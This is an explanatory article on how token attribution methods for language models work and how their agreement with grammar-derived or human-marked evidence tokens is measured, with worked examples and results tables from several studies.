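# Evaluating whether attribution methods identify the correct input tokens behind model predictions

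## What attribution methods compute and what it means for them to be correct

An attribution method, which some researchers call a saliency method, scores each piece of a language model's input for its contribution to one prediction. The scores usually appear as a sentence with some words shaded more darkly than others, and people read the shading as an explanation of the model's output. Developers use the scores to trace a mistake to its source, or to check whether a translation system picks a pronoun because of a gender stereotype about nurses and doctors.

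An attribution method's scores may be wrong, so evaluating the method means checking whether the words with high scores are the ones behind the prediction. One common way is to compare the scores with evidence tokens, the parts of the input that an outside source, such as a grammar rule or a human reader, marks as the right basis for the prediction.

### One sentence and one prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. It generates longer responses by sampling from these probabilities one token at a time (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*). Suppose each word in "The pictures of the cat" is one token. A model that has learned English should continue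 with "are" rather than "is", because the subject, "pictures", is plural. "Pictures" is the cue, the word that supports the predicted form, and "cat" is an attractor, a similar word that supports the other form.

Inside the model, each token becomes an embedding, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. The layers of the network transform these lists and leave a final vector $h$ at the last position. The model also stores a vector $w_t$ for every vocabulary item $t$. The product of the two is that item's logit, a raw score which the model then converts into a probability:

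$$\ell_t = h \cdot w_t, \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

If the logit of "are" exceeds that of "is" by 1, "are" is about 2.7 times as probable.

A correct "are" does not show how the model arrived at it. The model may have used the plural ending of "pictures", but it could also favour "are" after any phrase of this shape, whatever the nouns, or because "of the" happened to precede plural verbs often in its training data. All of these models give the correct verb for this sentence. They differ on "The picture of the cat", where a model that depends on the subject's number switches to "is" and a model with a plural default does not. A correct prediction is right for the wrong reasons if it rests on a default, an irrelevant token or a shortcut (a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without being a valid reason for it). Attribution scores are supposed to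 distinguish right reasons from wrong ones using only the original sentence.

### How the methods arrive at their scores

In the formulas below, $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, $x$ is the whole input, $f(x)$ is the logit of "are" and $\phi_i$ is the score for token $i$. Some methods can also explain the difference between the logits of "are" and "is". This is called contrastive attribution, and a later section covers it.

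The simplest method takes the gradient, the rate at which $f$ changes when an embedding moves slightly, and measures its length:

$$\phi_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert$$

A length is never negative, so this gradient norm cannot show whether a word raised or lowered the logit. The worse weakness is saturation, where the gradient is small even though the feature accounts for practically all of the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ with a single input feature at $x = 1$. Moving the feature from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at $x = 1$ is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened out by then.

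Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the embedding itself and adds up the products over the embedding's dimensions:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

This restores the sign. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) compared both ways of condensing a gradient into one score per word and found the norm much worse. Saturation is still a problem, and the score in the example above is still 0.034.

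Integrated gradients (IG) deals with saturation by collecting gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, meant to stand for "no information", to the real input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores then add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, and the saturated feature gets its full 0.993. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Ding and Koehn used 100 steps, while *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) used 20, with the embedding of the end-of-text token as the baseline. The method's weakness is the baseline, since nobody knows which embedding should represent the absence of a word. Sarpong and Commey show how much the scores depend on the baseline, using the function $f =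 x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Each feature gets half the total when the baseline is (0, 0), but the second feature gets all of it when the baseline is (1, 0). Another problem, specific to text, is that most points on the line between two embeddings correspond to no word, as the course notes in Bau Lab's *Week 7* point out.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $N$ copies of the input, each with random noise $\epsilon_k$ added to the embeddings:

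$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f(x + \epsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}$$

The original method only averages the gradients, and Ding and Koehn add the multiplication by $x_i$ to get a score per word. Averaging evens out gradients that vary sharply from one point to the next. However, the noise level is an arbitrary choice, and it affects what the scores describe, because with more noise they describe a smoothed version of the model.

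Erasure, or occlusion, needs no gradients. It deletes a token or replaces it with a neutral one, runs the model again and records the drop:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\text{without } i})$$

Erasing a token is the easiest of these formulas to interpret, but it can leave strings like "The of the cat", which is not English, and a model's response to such a string may be poor evidence of how it handles normal sentences. Shilpika and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over every token that could have stood in that position, weighted by its probability. Erasing one token at a time can also miss tokens that carry the same information. In "Many pictures of the cat", both "many" and "pictures" signal a plural. If either is enough for the model, erasing just one changes little, so both score near zero.

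LIME and Shapley methods respond to this by hiding many combinations of tokens. LIME draws random masks $z$, in which $z_i = 0$ hides token $i$, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a weighted linear approximation

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

and takes the coefficients as scores. They vary with the random draw and with the weighting of the masks. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, is the average change in output when token $i$ joins a set $S$ of visible tokens, over all the orders in which $n$ tokens could arrive:

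$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The five words of the example give 32 sets to try, and twenty tokens give more than a million, so software such as SHAP tries only a sample of them. Even so, *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the computation needed for long texts as SHAP's main drawback. Like erasure, both methods feed the model inputs with some tokens missing.

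Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network. It starts with the logit of "are" as a stock of "relevance" and divides the stock among the units of each earlier layer in proportion to what they supplied. If $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

A unit that supplied 30% of another unit's input receives 30% of that unit's relevance. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the contributions in every layer should sum to the logit, so the total relevance stays the same throughout. A token's score is the relevance that reaches its embedding.

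The basic rule does not fit the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, because its attention layers multiply computed quantities by one another. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, added rules for these layers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) condenses the result into one line,

$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x f$$

that is, input times a gradient ($\odot$ multiplies entry by entry) in which the backward pass follows modified rules. This makes the method about as cheap as a single backward pass, according to the *AttnLRP* abstract. The scores depend on the choice of rules, however, and the books do not always balance. *Revisiting LRP* objects that earlier versions for transformers leave out positional encoding, the component that carries word order, and so lose part of the relevance.

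Attention weights are the remaining candidate, and the most tempting one, since the model computes them anyway. At each position, each attention head assigns weights to the tokens so far and mixes their information accordingly. Summing the weights $A$ from the last position $n$ to token $i$ over all layers $l$ and heads $m$ gives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{l}\sum_{m} A^{(l,m)}_{n,i}$$

After a few layers, though, the vector at the position of "cat" also contains information from "pictures". A large weight on "cat" may then reflect the model's use of information from "pictures". Attention rollout is meant to correct for this mixing by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers, but it treats the network as if it were linear. Shilpika and colleagues also cite Jain and Wallace's 2019 finding that substantially different attention patterns can yield similar predictions.

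Most of these methods are still used. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses the gradient, gradient times input, IG, attention weights and attention rollout as baselines on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. It omits SmoothGrad and LIME, although Inseq, a software library for attribution in text generation, still offers LIME. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang et al., 2026) uses AttnLRP to examine failures of Qwen3 models. New methods also keep appearing, and when each one comes out ahead in its own comparison, outsiders have little basis for choosing among them. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) reports that its gradient-based scores beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports the best results for its own method and low or even negative ones for IG and attention.

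### Different methods, different answers

The choice of method matters because the methods give conflicting results. Ding and Koehn give the example of a transformer that reads "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe" and predicts "are". The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and IG distribute importance differently over these seven words, even though the model and prediction are the same.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods disagree. They applied six methods (LIME, a Shapley method and four based on gradients) to a small neural network that sorted news texts by topic, and compared each pair of methods on their eleven highest-ranked words. Rank agreement, the share of those eleven places in which both methods put the same word, was below 0.1 for most pairs. This measure is strict because one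 word out of place can shift all the words below it. The share of top words that two methods had in common, in any order, reached 0.61 for the gradient and gradient times input. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had encountered such disagreements in their own work. When practitioners were shown conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

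Sarpong and Commey think that much of this disagreement is not error. IG measures different things when computed from two different baselines, and both results are correct. The same is true of methods that define the absence of a word differently. This is mathematically right, but it is not much help to a developer who wants to know whether the model relied on "pictures". For that developer, a score that measures something else is misleading, however well defined it is.

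When attribution methods disagree, it is hard to tell by inspection which is right. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a model was asked for a travel itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style without commas, but it wrote a comma anyway. To explain why the model chose the comma over "and", the gradient method gave its highest scores to words like "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while two versions of LRP gave high scores to "not allowed" and "commas". Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that LRP is more faithful. But the request for Shakespearean style may have led the model to break the comma rule, in which case the gradient scores would be more accurate. The example alone shows only that the LRP scores look more sensible to a reader. Better support for LRP comes from their test on 60 failures, in which they masked the highest-scoring tokens until the model dropped its wrong answer. This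 took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with the other version of LRP and 3.7 with the gradient method.

### Plausible scores and faithful scores

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Attribution scores are plausible to the extent that they match what people consider the right evidence, and faithful to the extent that they match what the model used. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge trusts reasoning that never took place, which may be worse than having no explanation.

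Suppose the model correctly predicts "are", and "pictures" is the evidence token according to the rules of grammar. The model may have used "pictures" or other tokens, and the attribution method may or may not correctly identify what the model used.

| | The method reports truly | The method reports falsely |
|---|---|---|
| **The model used "pictures"** | "Pictures" scores highest. The scores match the evidence and are faithful. | Another word, perhaps "cat", scores highest. The scores do not match, and the fault lies with the method. |
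| **The model used something else** | That other token scores highest. The scores do not match, and they have exposed a bad reason. | "Pictures" may score highest. The scores match the evidence but are unfaithful. |

A match with human evidence can therefore arise in two of the four cases, and in one of them the method hides a fault in the model. A later section discusses the dispute over how much agreement with people proves. A mismatch may mean a bad method or a bad model, and the scores alone do not show which. Bau Lab's notes suggest that if a model writes "The key to the cabinets are" and IG gives "cabinets" a high score, the model attended to the wrong noun. That follows only if IG is faithful on this sentence.

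Real cases are less clear-cut than those in the table. A model may produce "are" partly because of "pictures" and partly because of a general tendency to produce "are", so Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. Such a tendency may also have no location in the input. Tan and colleagues describe an error on a mathematics problem where the preference for the wrong token came overwhelmingly from the model's internal biases, most visibly through the marker that opens every input, and hardly at all from the reasoning in the prompt. Attributing that error to any content word would have been incorrect.

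Ding and Koehn describe a prediction that could belong in either of the two mismatch cells. Given the text "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery", a small transformer correctly predicted a singular verb. The subject is "fact", but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and IG all gave their highest score to "recovery", which is also singular. Perhaps the model took the number from the nearest noun and was right by luck. But all three methods rely on the model's gradients, so they could share a mistake, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated methods would be.

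## How agreement between attribution scores and marked tokens is measured

A single odd case like "recovery" can raise doubts about an attribution method, but evaluating the method requires measuring agreement on many sentences. For each sentence, researchers compare two lists of equal length: the attribution scores $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ and the labels $e_1, \dots, e_n$, where $e_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is evidence and 0 otherwise. Each comparison gives a number, and researchers average these numbers over all test sentences to get the method's result. At least eight ways of comparing the lists are in use, and the choice among them can determine which method ranks highest.

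This invented example reuses "The pictures of the cat". The model predicts "are", and "pictures" is the only evidence token, so $e = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0)$. Method A returns the scores 0.05, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. Method B returns 0.10, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.35. A ranks "cat" first and "pictures" second, while B ranks "pictures" first and "cat" second.

### Eight measures on one sentence

*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) adapted the pointing game from computer vision. A method scores a hit if its highest-scoring token is an evidence token, and its accuracy is the share of sentences with a hit. Here B scores a hit and A does not. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) uses the same idea under the name Hit@1, but the items to find are components of an AI agent's run.

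Ding and Koehn use a cue-above-attractor test. If the model predicted the correct verb form, the method passes when the highest score among the cues $C$ exceeds the highest score among the attractors $D$:

$$\max_{i \in C} \phi_i > \max_{i \in D} \phi_i$$

If the model predicted the wrong form, the test reverses the inequality, since an attractor should then be responsible for the prediction. B passes and A fails. The test ignores all other words, so a method could give "of" the highest score in the sentence and still pass. Ding and Koehn acknowledge this limitation.

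Probes needed is the number of tokens one must check, from the highest score down, to reach an evidence token. It is 2 for A and 1 for B. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by that number, so 1/2 for A and 1 for B, and its average over sentences is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Some papers count probes from 0. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) reports an average of 0.09 probes for one method, which would be impossible if the first token counted as 1.

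Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, dropped the "probes needed" metric because they considered it redundant with MRR. The two are redundant for a single sentence, but their averages over several sentences can favor different methods. A method that ranks the evidence 1st in one sentence and 9th in another needs 5 probes on average and has an MRR of 0.56. A method that ranks it 3rd both times needs 3 probes but has an MRR of 0.33. MRR depends mostly on how often the evidence ranks at or near the top, while the average number of probes depends mostly on how far down the evidence ranks when the method misses it.

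The dot product uses the scores themselves and adds up those of the evidence tokens:

$$\phi \cdot e = \sum_i \phi_i e_i$$

This gives 0.30 for A and 0.40 for B. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence also uses the sizes of the scores, but treats both lists as probability distributions. Yin, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?*, turn the 0/1 list into a distribution $q$ that is uniform over the evidence tokens, with a tiny constant everywhere else, and compute

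$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \phi) = \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{\phi_i}$$

Lower values are better. With one evidence token, the result is approximately $-\ln \phi_i$ for that token, which is 1.20 for A and 0.92 for B. The formula requires positive scores that sum to 1.

Token F1 requires a selection instead of scores, so the evaluator keeps the $k$ highest-scoring tokens. Precision $P$ is the share of selected tokens that are evidence, recall $R$ is the share of evidence tokens in the selection, and

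$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With $k = 1$, A selects "cat" and gets 0, while B selects "pictures" and gets 1. With $k = 2$, both select "pictures" and "cat", so both get 0.67.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids choosing $k$ by going through every possible cut. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, writes it as

$$\mathrm{AUPRC} = \sum_{n} (R_n - R_{n-1})\, P_n$$

where $P_n$ and $R_n$ are precision and recall after the top $n$ tokens. Recall rises only when the selection reaches an evidence token, so with one evidence token AUPRC is the same as the reciprocal rank.

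The last column of the table shows the chance value of each measure. For the dot product and KL divergence, this is the value when all five tokens score 0.20. For the other measures, it is the average over random orders of the five tokens.

| Measure | A | B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Cue above attractor | fail | pass | 0.50 |
| Probes needed (lower is better) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
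| Reciprocal rank | 0.50 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Dot product | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 1.20 | 0.92 | 1.61 |
| Token F1, $k = 1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Token F1, $k = 2$ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| AUPRC | 0.50 | 1 | 0.46 |

No measure scores A above B, but the size of the gap varies widely. On the pointing game, A scores zero and B gets full marks. A's dot product is three quarters of B's, and the two are equal on token F1 with $k = 2$. A's reciprocal rank is barely better than chance, although its dot product is 1.5 times chance. Measures based on rank can also change sharply when the attribution scores change only slightly. If B moved 0.03 from "pictures" to "cat", it would miss on the pointing game and its reciprocal rank would halve, while its dot product would only fall from 0.40 to 0.37.

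### Choices that change the result

Whether the scores keep their sign can matter more than the choice of measure. Gradient norms discard the sign. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) tests an alternative that keeps it, the mean over a word's embedding dimensions. Suppose A's score of 0.50 for "cat" was really −0.50, because "cat" pushed the model towards "is". With the sign kept, "cat" falls to last place and A gets its hit.

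Signs also distort the dot product. Ferrando and colleagues left this measure out of their evaluation because it favours the gradient norm, which is always positive. A method with signed scores loses credit whenever it gives an evidence token a negative score. If it gives the evidence token 0.5 in one sentence and −0.5 in the next, its average is 0. Taking absolute values raises the average to 0.5 without making the method any better at finding evidence.

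Yin and Neubig's results contain a clear case. They tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on choices such as "herself" over "himself" after "Katherine can't help". Erasure ranked the evidence slightly better than random scores did, with an MRR of 0.76 against 0.72. Its average dot product, however, was −0.35, while the random scores, all of them positive, got 0.53. The two measures also disagreed about the winner among the contrastive methods:

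| Contrastive method | Dot product | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | −0.02 | 0.79 |

Gradient times input ranks the evidence almost as well as the gradient norm does, but it scores far lower on the dot product. MRR or AUPRC is therefore safer for comparing signed and unsigned methods.

Grammar rules and human readers mark whole words, but models read tokens, which can be parts of words, so a method may divide a word's importance among its pieces. *DePass* (2025) shows this with "Catalonia", which its model reads as "Catal" and "onia". If the model in the example read "pictures" as two pieces and B gave each 0.20, "cat" would come first with 0.35. Adding the scores of the two pieces would bring "pictures" back to 0.40 and give B a hit. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) instead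 uses the score of the highest-scoring piece, which would leave "pictures" at 0.20 and B without a hit. However, adding scores can favor words split into many pieces, because many small scores can produce a high total.

There is no agreed way to choose $k$. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, uses the average rationale length in each dataset when scores must be converted into a selection of tokens. Chiang and Lee set $k$ for each text to the average number of words its three annotators marked, rounded down. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) reports one version of F1 with $k$ equal to the number of marked tokens in each example, and another averaged over 19 cuts. Using a single $k$ for a whole dataset penalises even perfect rankings. For example, if $k$ is 3 and a sentence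 has one evidence token, F1 cannot exceed 0.5. Setting $k$ to the exact number of marked tokens in each example removes this problem, but a developer looking at a new prediction would not know that number.

Conclusions can also depend on how strictly the evaluator counts a partial match. Intersection-over-union (IOU) F1 counts a selected span as correct only if its overlap with a marked span is more than half of the two spans' combined extent. DeYoung and colleagues tested a model that selects its own rationales on movie reviews. Training it on human rationales raised IOU F1 from 0.012 to 0.124 but lowered token F1 from 0.322 to 0.285. The best method for selecting tokens may also not be the best for ranking them. In *Learning to Explain* (2026), the proposed method had the highest token F1 on all three tasks but not always the highest ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen evidence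 token scores higher than a randomly chosen other token.

The measures differ in how they treat sentences with several evidence tokens. In "Many pictures of the cat", the reciprocal rank is 1 if either "many" or "pictures" comes first, wherever the other one is. AUPRC depends on both ranks and falls to 0.70 if they are 1st and 5th. KL divergence also depends on how evenly the score is split between the two words. A method that puts 0.9 on "many" and nearly all the rest on "pictures" has a dot product of about 1, but its KL divergence is about 0.5 rather than 0. None of these measures can correct for a ground truth that leaves out a word the model could legitimately use. For this reason, Ferrando and colleagues discarded two groups of test sentences in which many items resembled "Many people have", where both the quantifier and the noun signal the plural.

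The size of the marked unit has a similar effect. *LIME-LLM* (2026) observes that deletion-based methods such as LIME often isolate single words, which gives high precision and low recall. Its own method replaces words with fluent alternatives and tends to credit whole phrases, so it loses precision where people marked only a few words. A method may therefore score low because it highlights more or less text than people did, even if it finds the right location.

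### What a score has to beat

An agreement score means little without a baseline such as random scoring, whose result depends on the length of the input and the share of tokens marked. If one token is marked as evidence, ordering the tokens randomly gives an expected MRR of 0.46 for a five-token input and 0.05 for a hundred-token input. In the *ERASER* datasets, the AUPRC of random scores ranged from 0.014 on medical articles averaging 4,761 tokens to 0.594 on commonsense questions averaging 28. Attention weights scored 0.506 on the articles, about 36 times the random baseline, but their 0.606 on the questions was barely above it. LIME scored 0.544 on the questions, which is worse than random.

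Some measures have a fixed chance level. Random scores have an expected ROC-AUC of 0.5 at any length. Chiang and Lee use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, from the observed agreement, $p_o$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

With $k = 1$ in the example, A's selection matches the evidence list at three of five positions, or 60%. Two lists with a single 1 each would match at 68% of positions by chance, so A's kappa is −0.25.

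Random scoring is an easy baseline to beat, because evidence is rarely spread evenly over a sentence. English subjects often stand directly before their verbs, so Poerner and colleagues also tested a rule that always selects the last word before the verb. It selected the subject in 66% to 67% of correctly predicted cases, compared with 27% for a random word. The gradient norm selected the subject in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the network. Its best result was well above the random baseline, but it did not beat the positional rule on any of the four networks, even though that rule uses no information from the model.

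Test sentences can also be chosen so that position misleads. Ding and Koehn used sentences such as "the consultant that loves the parents", where an attractor ("parents") comes between the subject ("consultant") and the upcoming verb. Always choosing the nearest noun passes their test in only 14% of the cases where the model is right, compared with 50% for a random choice. A method that simply favours recent words would score well on Poerner and colleagues' sentences and very poorly on these, so results need to be compared with both the nearest-noun and random baselines, computed on the same sentences.

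Even with a baseline, the measures may disagree on whether a method beats it. Yin and colleagues compared a translation model's attention with the words that professional translators had found useful for choosing a French pronoun. For attention to the French text written so far, the dot product was 0.10, better than the 0.04 for equal weights. KL divergence was 3.6 for both, and probes needed was worse for attention, at 13.5 against 12.6. The attention values were the best among all the model's layers and heads, a selection that gives attention an advantage over the baseline.

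When people mark the tokens, their disagreements also limit the score a method can reach. Suppose half the annotators mark "pictures" and the other half mark "The pictures". Selecting only "pictures" gives an F1 of 1 against the first half and 0.67 against the second, and selecting both words gives the reverse. Either way the average is 0.83, and no other selection does better. A method can therefore score below 1 without making a mistake. Researchers often use the agreement between annotators as a reference point (for Yin and colleagues' translators, an average F1 of 0.52), but a method can exceed it. In this example, annotators from different halves have an F1 of only 0.67 with each other, while a method can average 0.83 across all annotators.

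How evaluators combine conflicting marks also affects the limit. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025), which tests whether methods find the answer to a question in a text, averages over all the accepted answers. Chiang and Lee keep only the best match among three annotators, which would raise the limit in the example back to 1 but gives a method three chances to match by luck. A third option is to merge the marks into one list. In *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), Muscato, Chen and colleagues trained hate-speech classifiers to focus on the words people had marked. When they switched from the words marked by a majority to those marked by anyone, IOU F1 for one type of classifier on English posts rose from 0.14 to 0.50, while its AUPRC fell from 0.75 to 0.24.

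## Deriving the correct tokens from grammatical agreement

Grammar can supply evidence tokens without annotators, which avoids disagreements between them. An English present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, so the subject is the evidence for the verb's form. Researchers cut off a sentence such as "The pictures of the cat are" before the verb and have the model predict "are" or "is". They then check whether the attribution method gives its highest score to the subject. A parser, a program that works out how the words of a sentence depend on one another, can find the subject automatically. Researchers can also take the subject from a treebank, a collection of sentences with the grammatical structure already marked. Neither requires new human work, so a test can cover more than a million sentences.

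### Finding the subject in small recurrent networks

Poerner and colleagues ran such a test in 2018 on about 1.4 million sentences from the English Wikipedia. The sentences came from a corpus that Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg had published in 2016, with automatic labels for subjects and parts of speech. (A second experiment in the same paper used documents pieced together from several sources, a design that a later section covers.)

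The four models were small recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. They were an LSTM, a GRU and a faster "quasi-recurrent" version of each. Their only task was to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, so they were not language models. They were right in 98.5% to 99.1% of cases.

Let $m$ be the position of the highest attribution score, $s$ the position of the subject and $\hat{y}$ the number that the network predicts. Poerner and colleagues used two criteria for a hit in the pointing game:

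$$\text{subject hit: } m = s \qquad\qquad \text{number hit: } \mathrm{number}(m) = \hat{y}$$

One test item is "the link provided by the editor above", for which the network correctly predicted a singular verb. A method gets both hits if it scores "link" highest, but only the number hit if it scores "editor" highest, because "editor" is singular but not the subject. The number hit also applies to wrong predictions, which a noun of the wrong number may have caused.

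The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four networks. DeepLIFT is similar to LRP and measures contributions relative to a baseline input. The gradient methods explain the logit.

| Method | Subject hit, correct prediction | Number hit, correct prediction | Number hit, wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 86–91% | 91–95% | 52–63% |
| DeepLIFT | 85–91% | 90–95% | 52–63% |
| Occlusion (one word blanked) | 85–91% | 88–94% | 44–50% |
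| Integrated gradients | 78–90% | 83–94% | 46–54% |
| Deletion of one word | 79–81% | 84–87% | 43–45% |
| Gradient times input | 56–81% | 59–85% | 34–46% |
| LIME variant | 62–67% | 74–82% | 52–55% |
| Gradient norm | 19–63% | 22–73% | 9–19% |
| Last word before the verb | 66–67% | 76–77% | 21–27% |
| Random word | 27% | 33% | 12–13% |

LRP and DeepLIFT were the most consistent methods. Their lead over the last-word rule was modest partly because two thirds of the subjects stood directly before the verb, where that rule finds them. Even if LRP found all of those, it must also have found between 59% and 73% of the subjects further away, depending on the network.

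Some of the weaker results have plausible explanations. Because the gradient norm has no sign, a plural attractor can score as high as a singular subject. Deleting a word disturbs sentence structure more than blanking it does. The LIME variant runs the network on stretches of at most six words, so it cannot detect a link between a verb and a distant subject. In a long sentence whose subject was "information", it highlighted singular nouns regardless of their position.

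All methods had fewer number hits when the network was wrong. LRP fell from 91–95% to 52–63%, but random choice fell more steeply, from 33% to about 12%, because nouns of the wrong number are rarer in these sentences. Relative to chance, LRP therefore did better on wrong predictions (more than four times the random rate) than on correct ones (nearly three times). Some of its misses may not be mistakes either. If the network fell back on a default, no noun caused the error, and a method that correctly points to none gets no hit.

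Ferrando and colleagues later compared correct and wrong predictions by measuring how much the evidence tokens added to the logit difference between the two forms. They found that these tokens added less when GPT-2 XL chose the wrong form, and concluded that a model is much more likely to fail if they contribute little. But the drop is partly arithmetic, because the contributions add up to the logit difference. That difference is negative when the model is wrong, so some contributions have to be lower.

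### Cues and attractors in full language models

When a language model predicts a verb, it has to choose the word as well as its number. Ding and Koehn illustrate this with "At the polling station people", after which a model might predict "vote". The subject, "people", determines the verb's number, but "polling station" is the reason for choosing "vote" over "sing". An evaluation based on agreement would count a high score for "polling station" as an error, even though the phrase explains the choice of word.

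To solve this, they replaced the model's final layer with a probe, a new layer trained to predict only the number of the next verb or the gender of the next pronoun, and left the rest of the model unchanged. Gradients computed from the probe's output mostly exclude the reasons for choosing "vote" over "sing", so agreement becomes a fairer standard. However, the scores now explain the probe. If the probe relies on number information that the model's final layer ignores, the scores do not explain the word the model would have produced.

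Ding and Koehn trained three language models of 154 to 247 million parameters: an LSTM, a quasi-recurrent network (QRNN) and a transformer. They tested them on four datasets, two of them natural text and two built from templates:

| Dataset | Prediction | Text | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | Number of a verb | Natural sentences | 1,448 |
| Syneval | Number of a verb | Template sentences | 6,280 |
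| CoNLL-2012 | Gender of a pronoun | Natural documents | 586 |
| Winobias | Gender of a pronoun | Template sentences | 1,000 |

The selection favoured difficult items. Each of the 1,448 Penn Treebank items, drawn from 49,168 sentences, had at least one attractor and at least one word between subject and verb. In the CoNLL items, which can be hundreds of words long, the nearest person mentioned before the pronoun always had the other gender. The gender labels are less certain than the number labels, because Ding and Koehn had to infer them from linked pronouns, titles such as "Mr." and software that guesses gender from names.

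The Winobias items have no single correct answer. For example, "The bride examined the son for injuries because" can continue with either "she" or "he". Ding and Koehn treated the feminine pronoun as the expected one, which makes "bride" the cue and "son" the attractor. Passing this dataset shows only that a method gives higher scores to the noun whose gender matches the predicted pronoun, whichever pronoun that is.

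For verbs, the cue set contains all nouns with the same number as the correct verb, and the attractor set contains all nouns with the other number. The cue-above-attractor test reverses its condition for wrong predictions. It is more lenient than Poerner and colleagues' subject hit because a cue need not be the subject. In the earlier example, all three methods scored "recovery" above the subject "fact". They still pass the cue-above-attractor test because "recovery" is also singular and the only attractor is "years".

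The next table shows how often each method passed. A random choice passes about half the time. All three methods multiply the gradient by the embedding, so "plain gradient" here means gradient times input.

| Model and method | Penn Treebank | Syneval | CoNLL | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, plain gradient | 45% | 30% | 29% | 40% |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 78% | 95% | 80% | 98% |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 82% | 89% | 59% | 88% |
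| QRNN, plain gradient | 46% | 51% | 67% | 24% |
| QRNN, SmoothGrad | 58% | 71% | 50% | 79% |
| QRNN, integrated gradients | 70% | 80% | 74% | 77% |
| Transformer, plain gradient | 55% | 72% | 67% | 78% |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 84% | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 73% | 85% | 83% | 81% |

The plain gradient was worse than the other two methods in all but one comparison, and on the LSTM it was below chance on all four datasets. Neither SmoothGrad nor integrated gradients was clearly better overall. SmoothGrad was better on the transformer throughout, but on the Penn Treebank integrated gradients was better on both other networks. The transformer led by the most on the long CoNLL documents. Ding and Koehn suspect that gradients fade as they pass back through the many steps of a recurrent network, whereas attention gives a transformer direct access to distant words.

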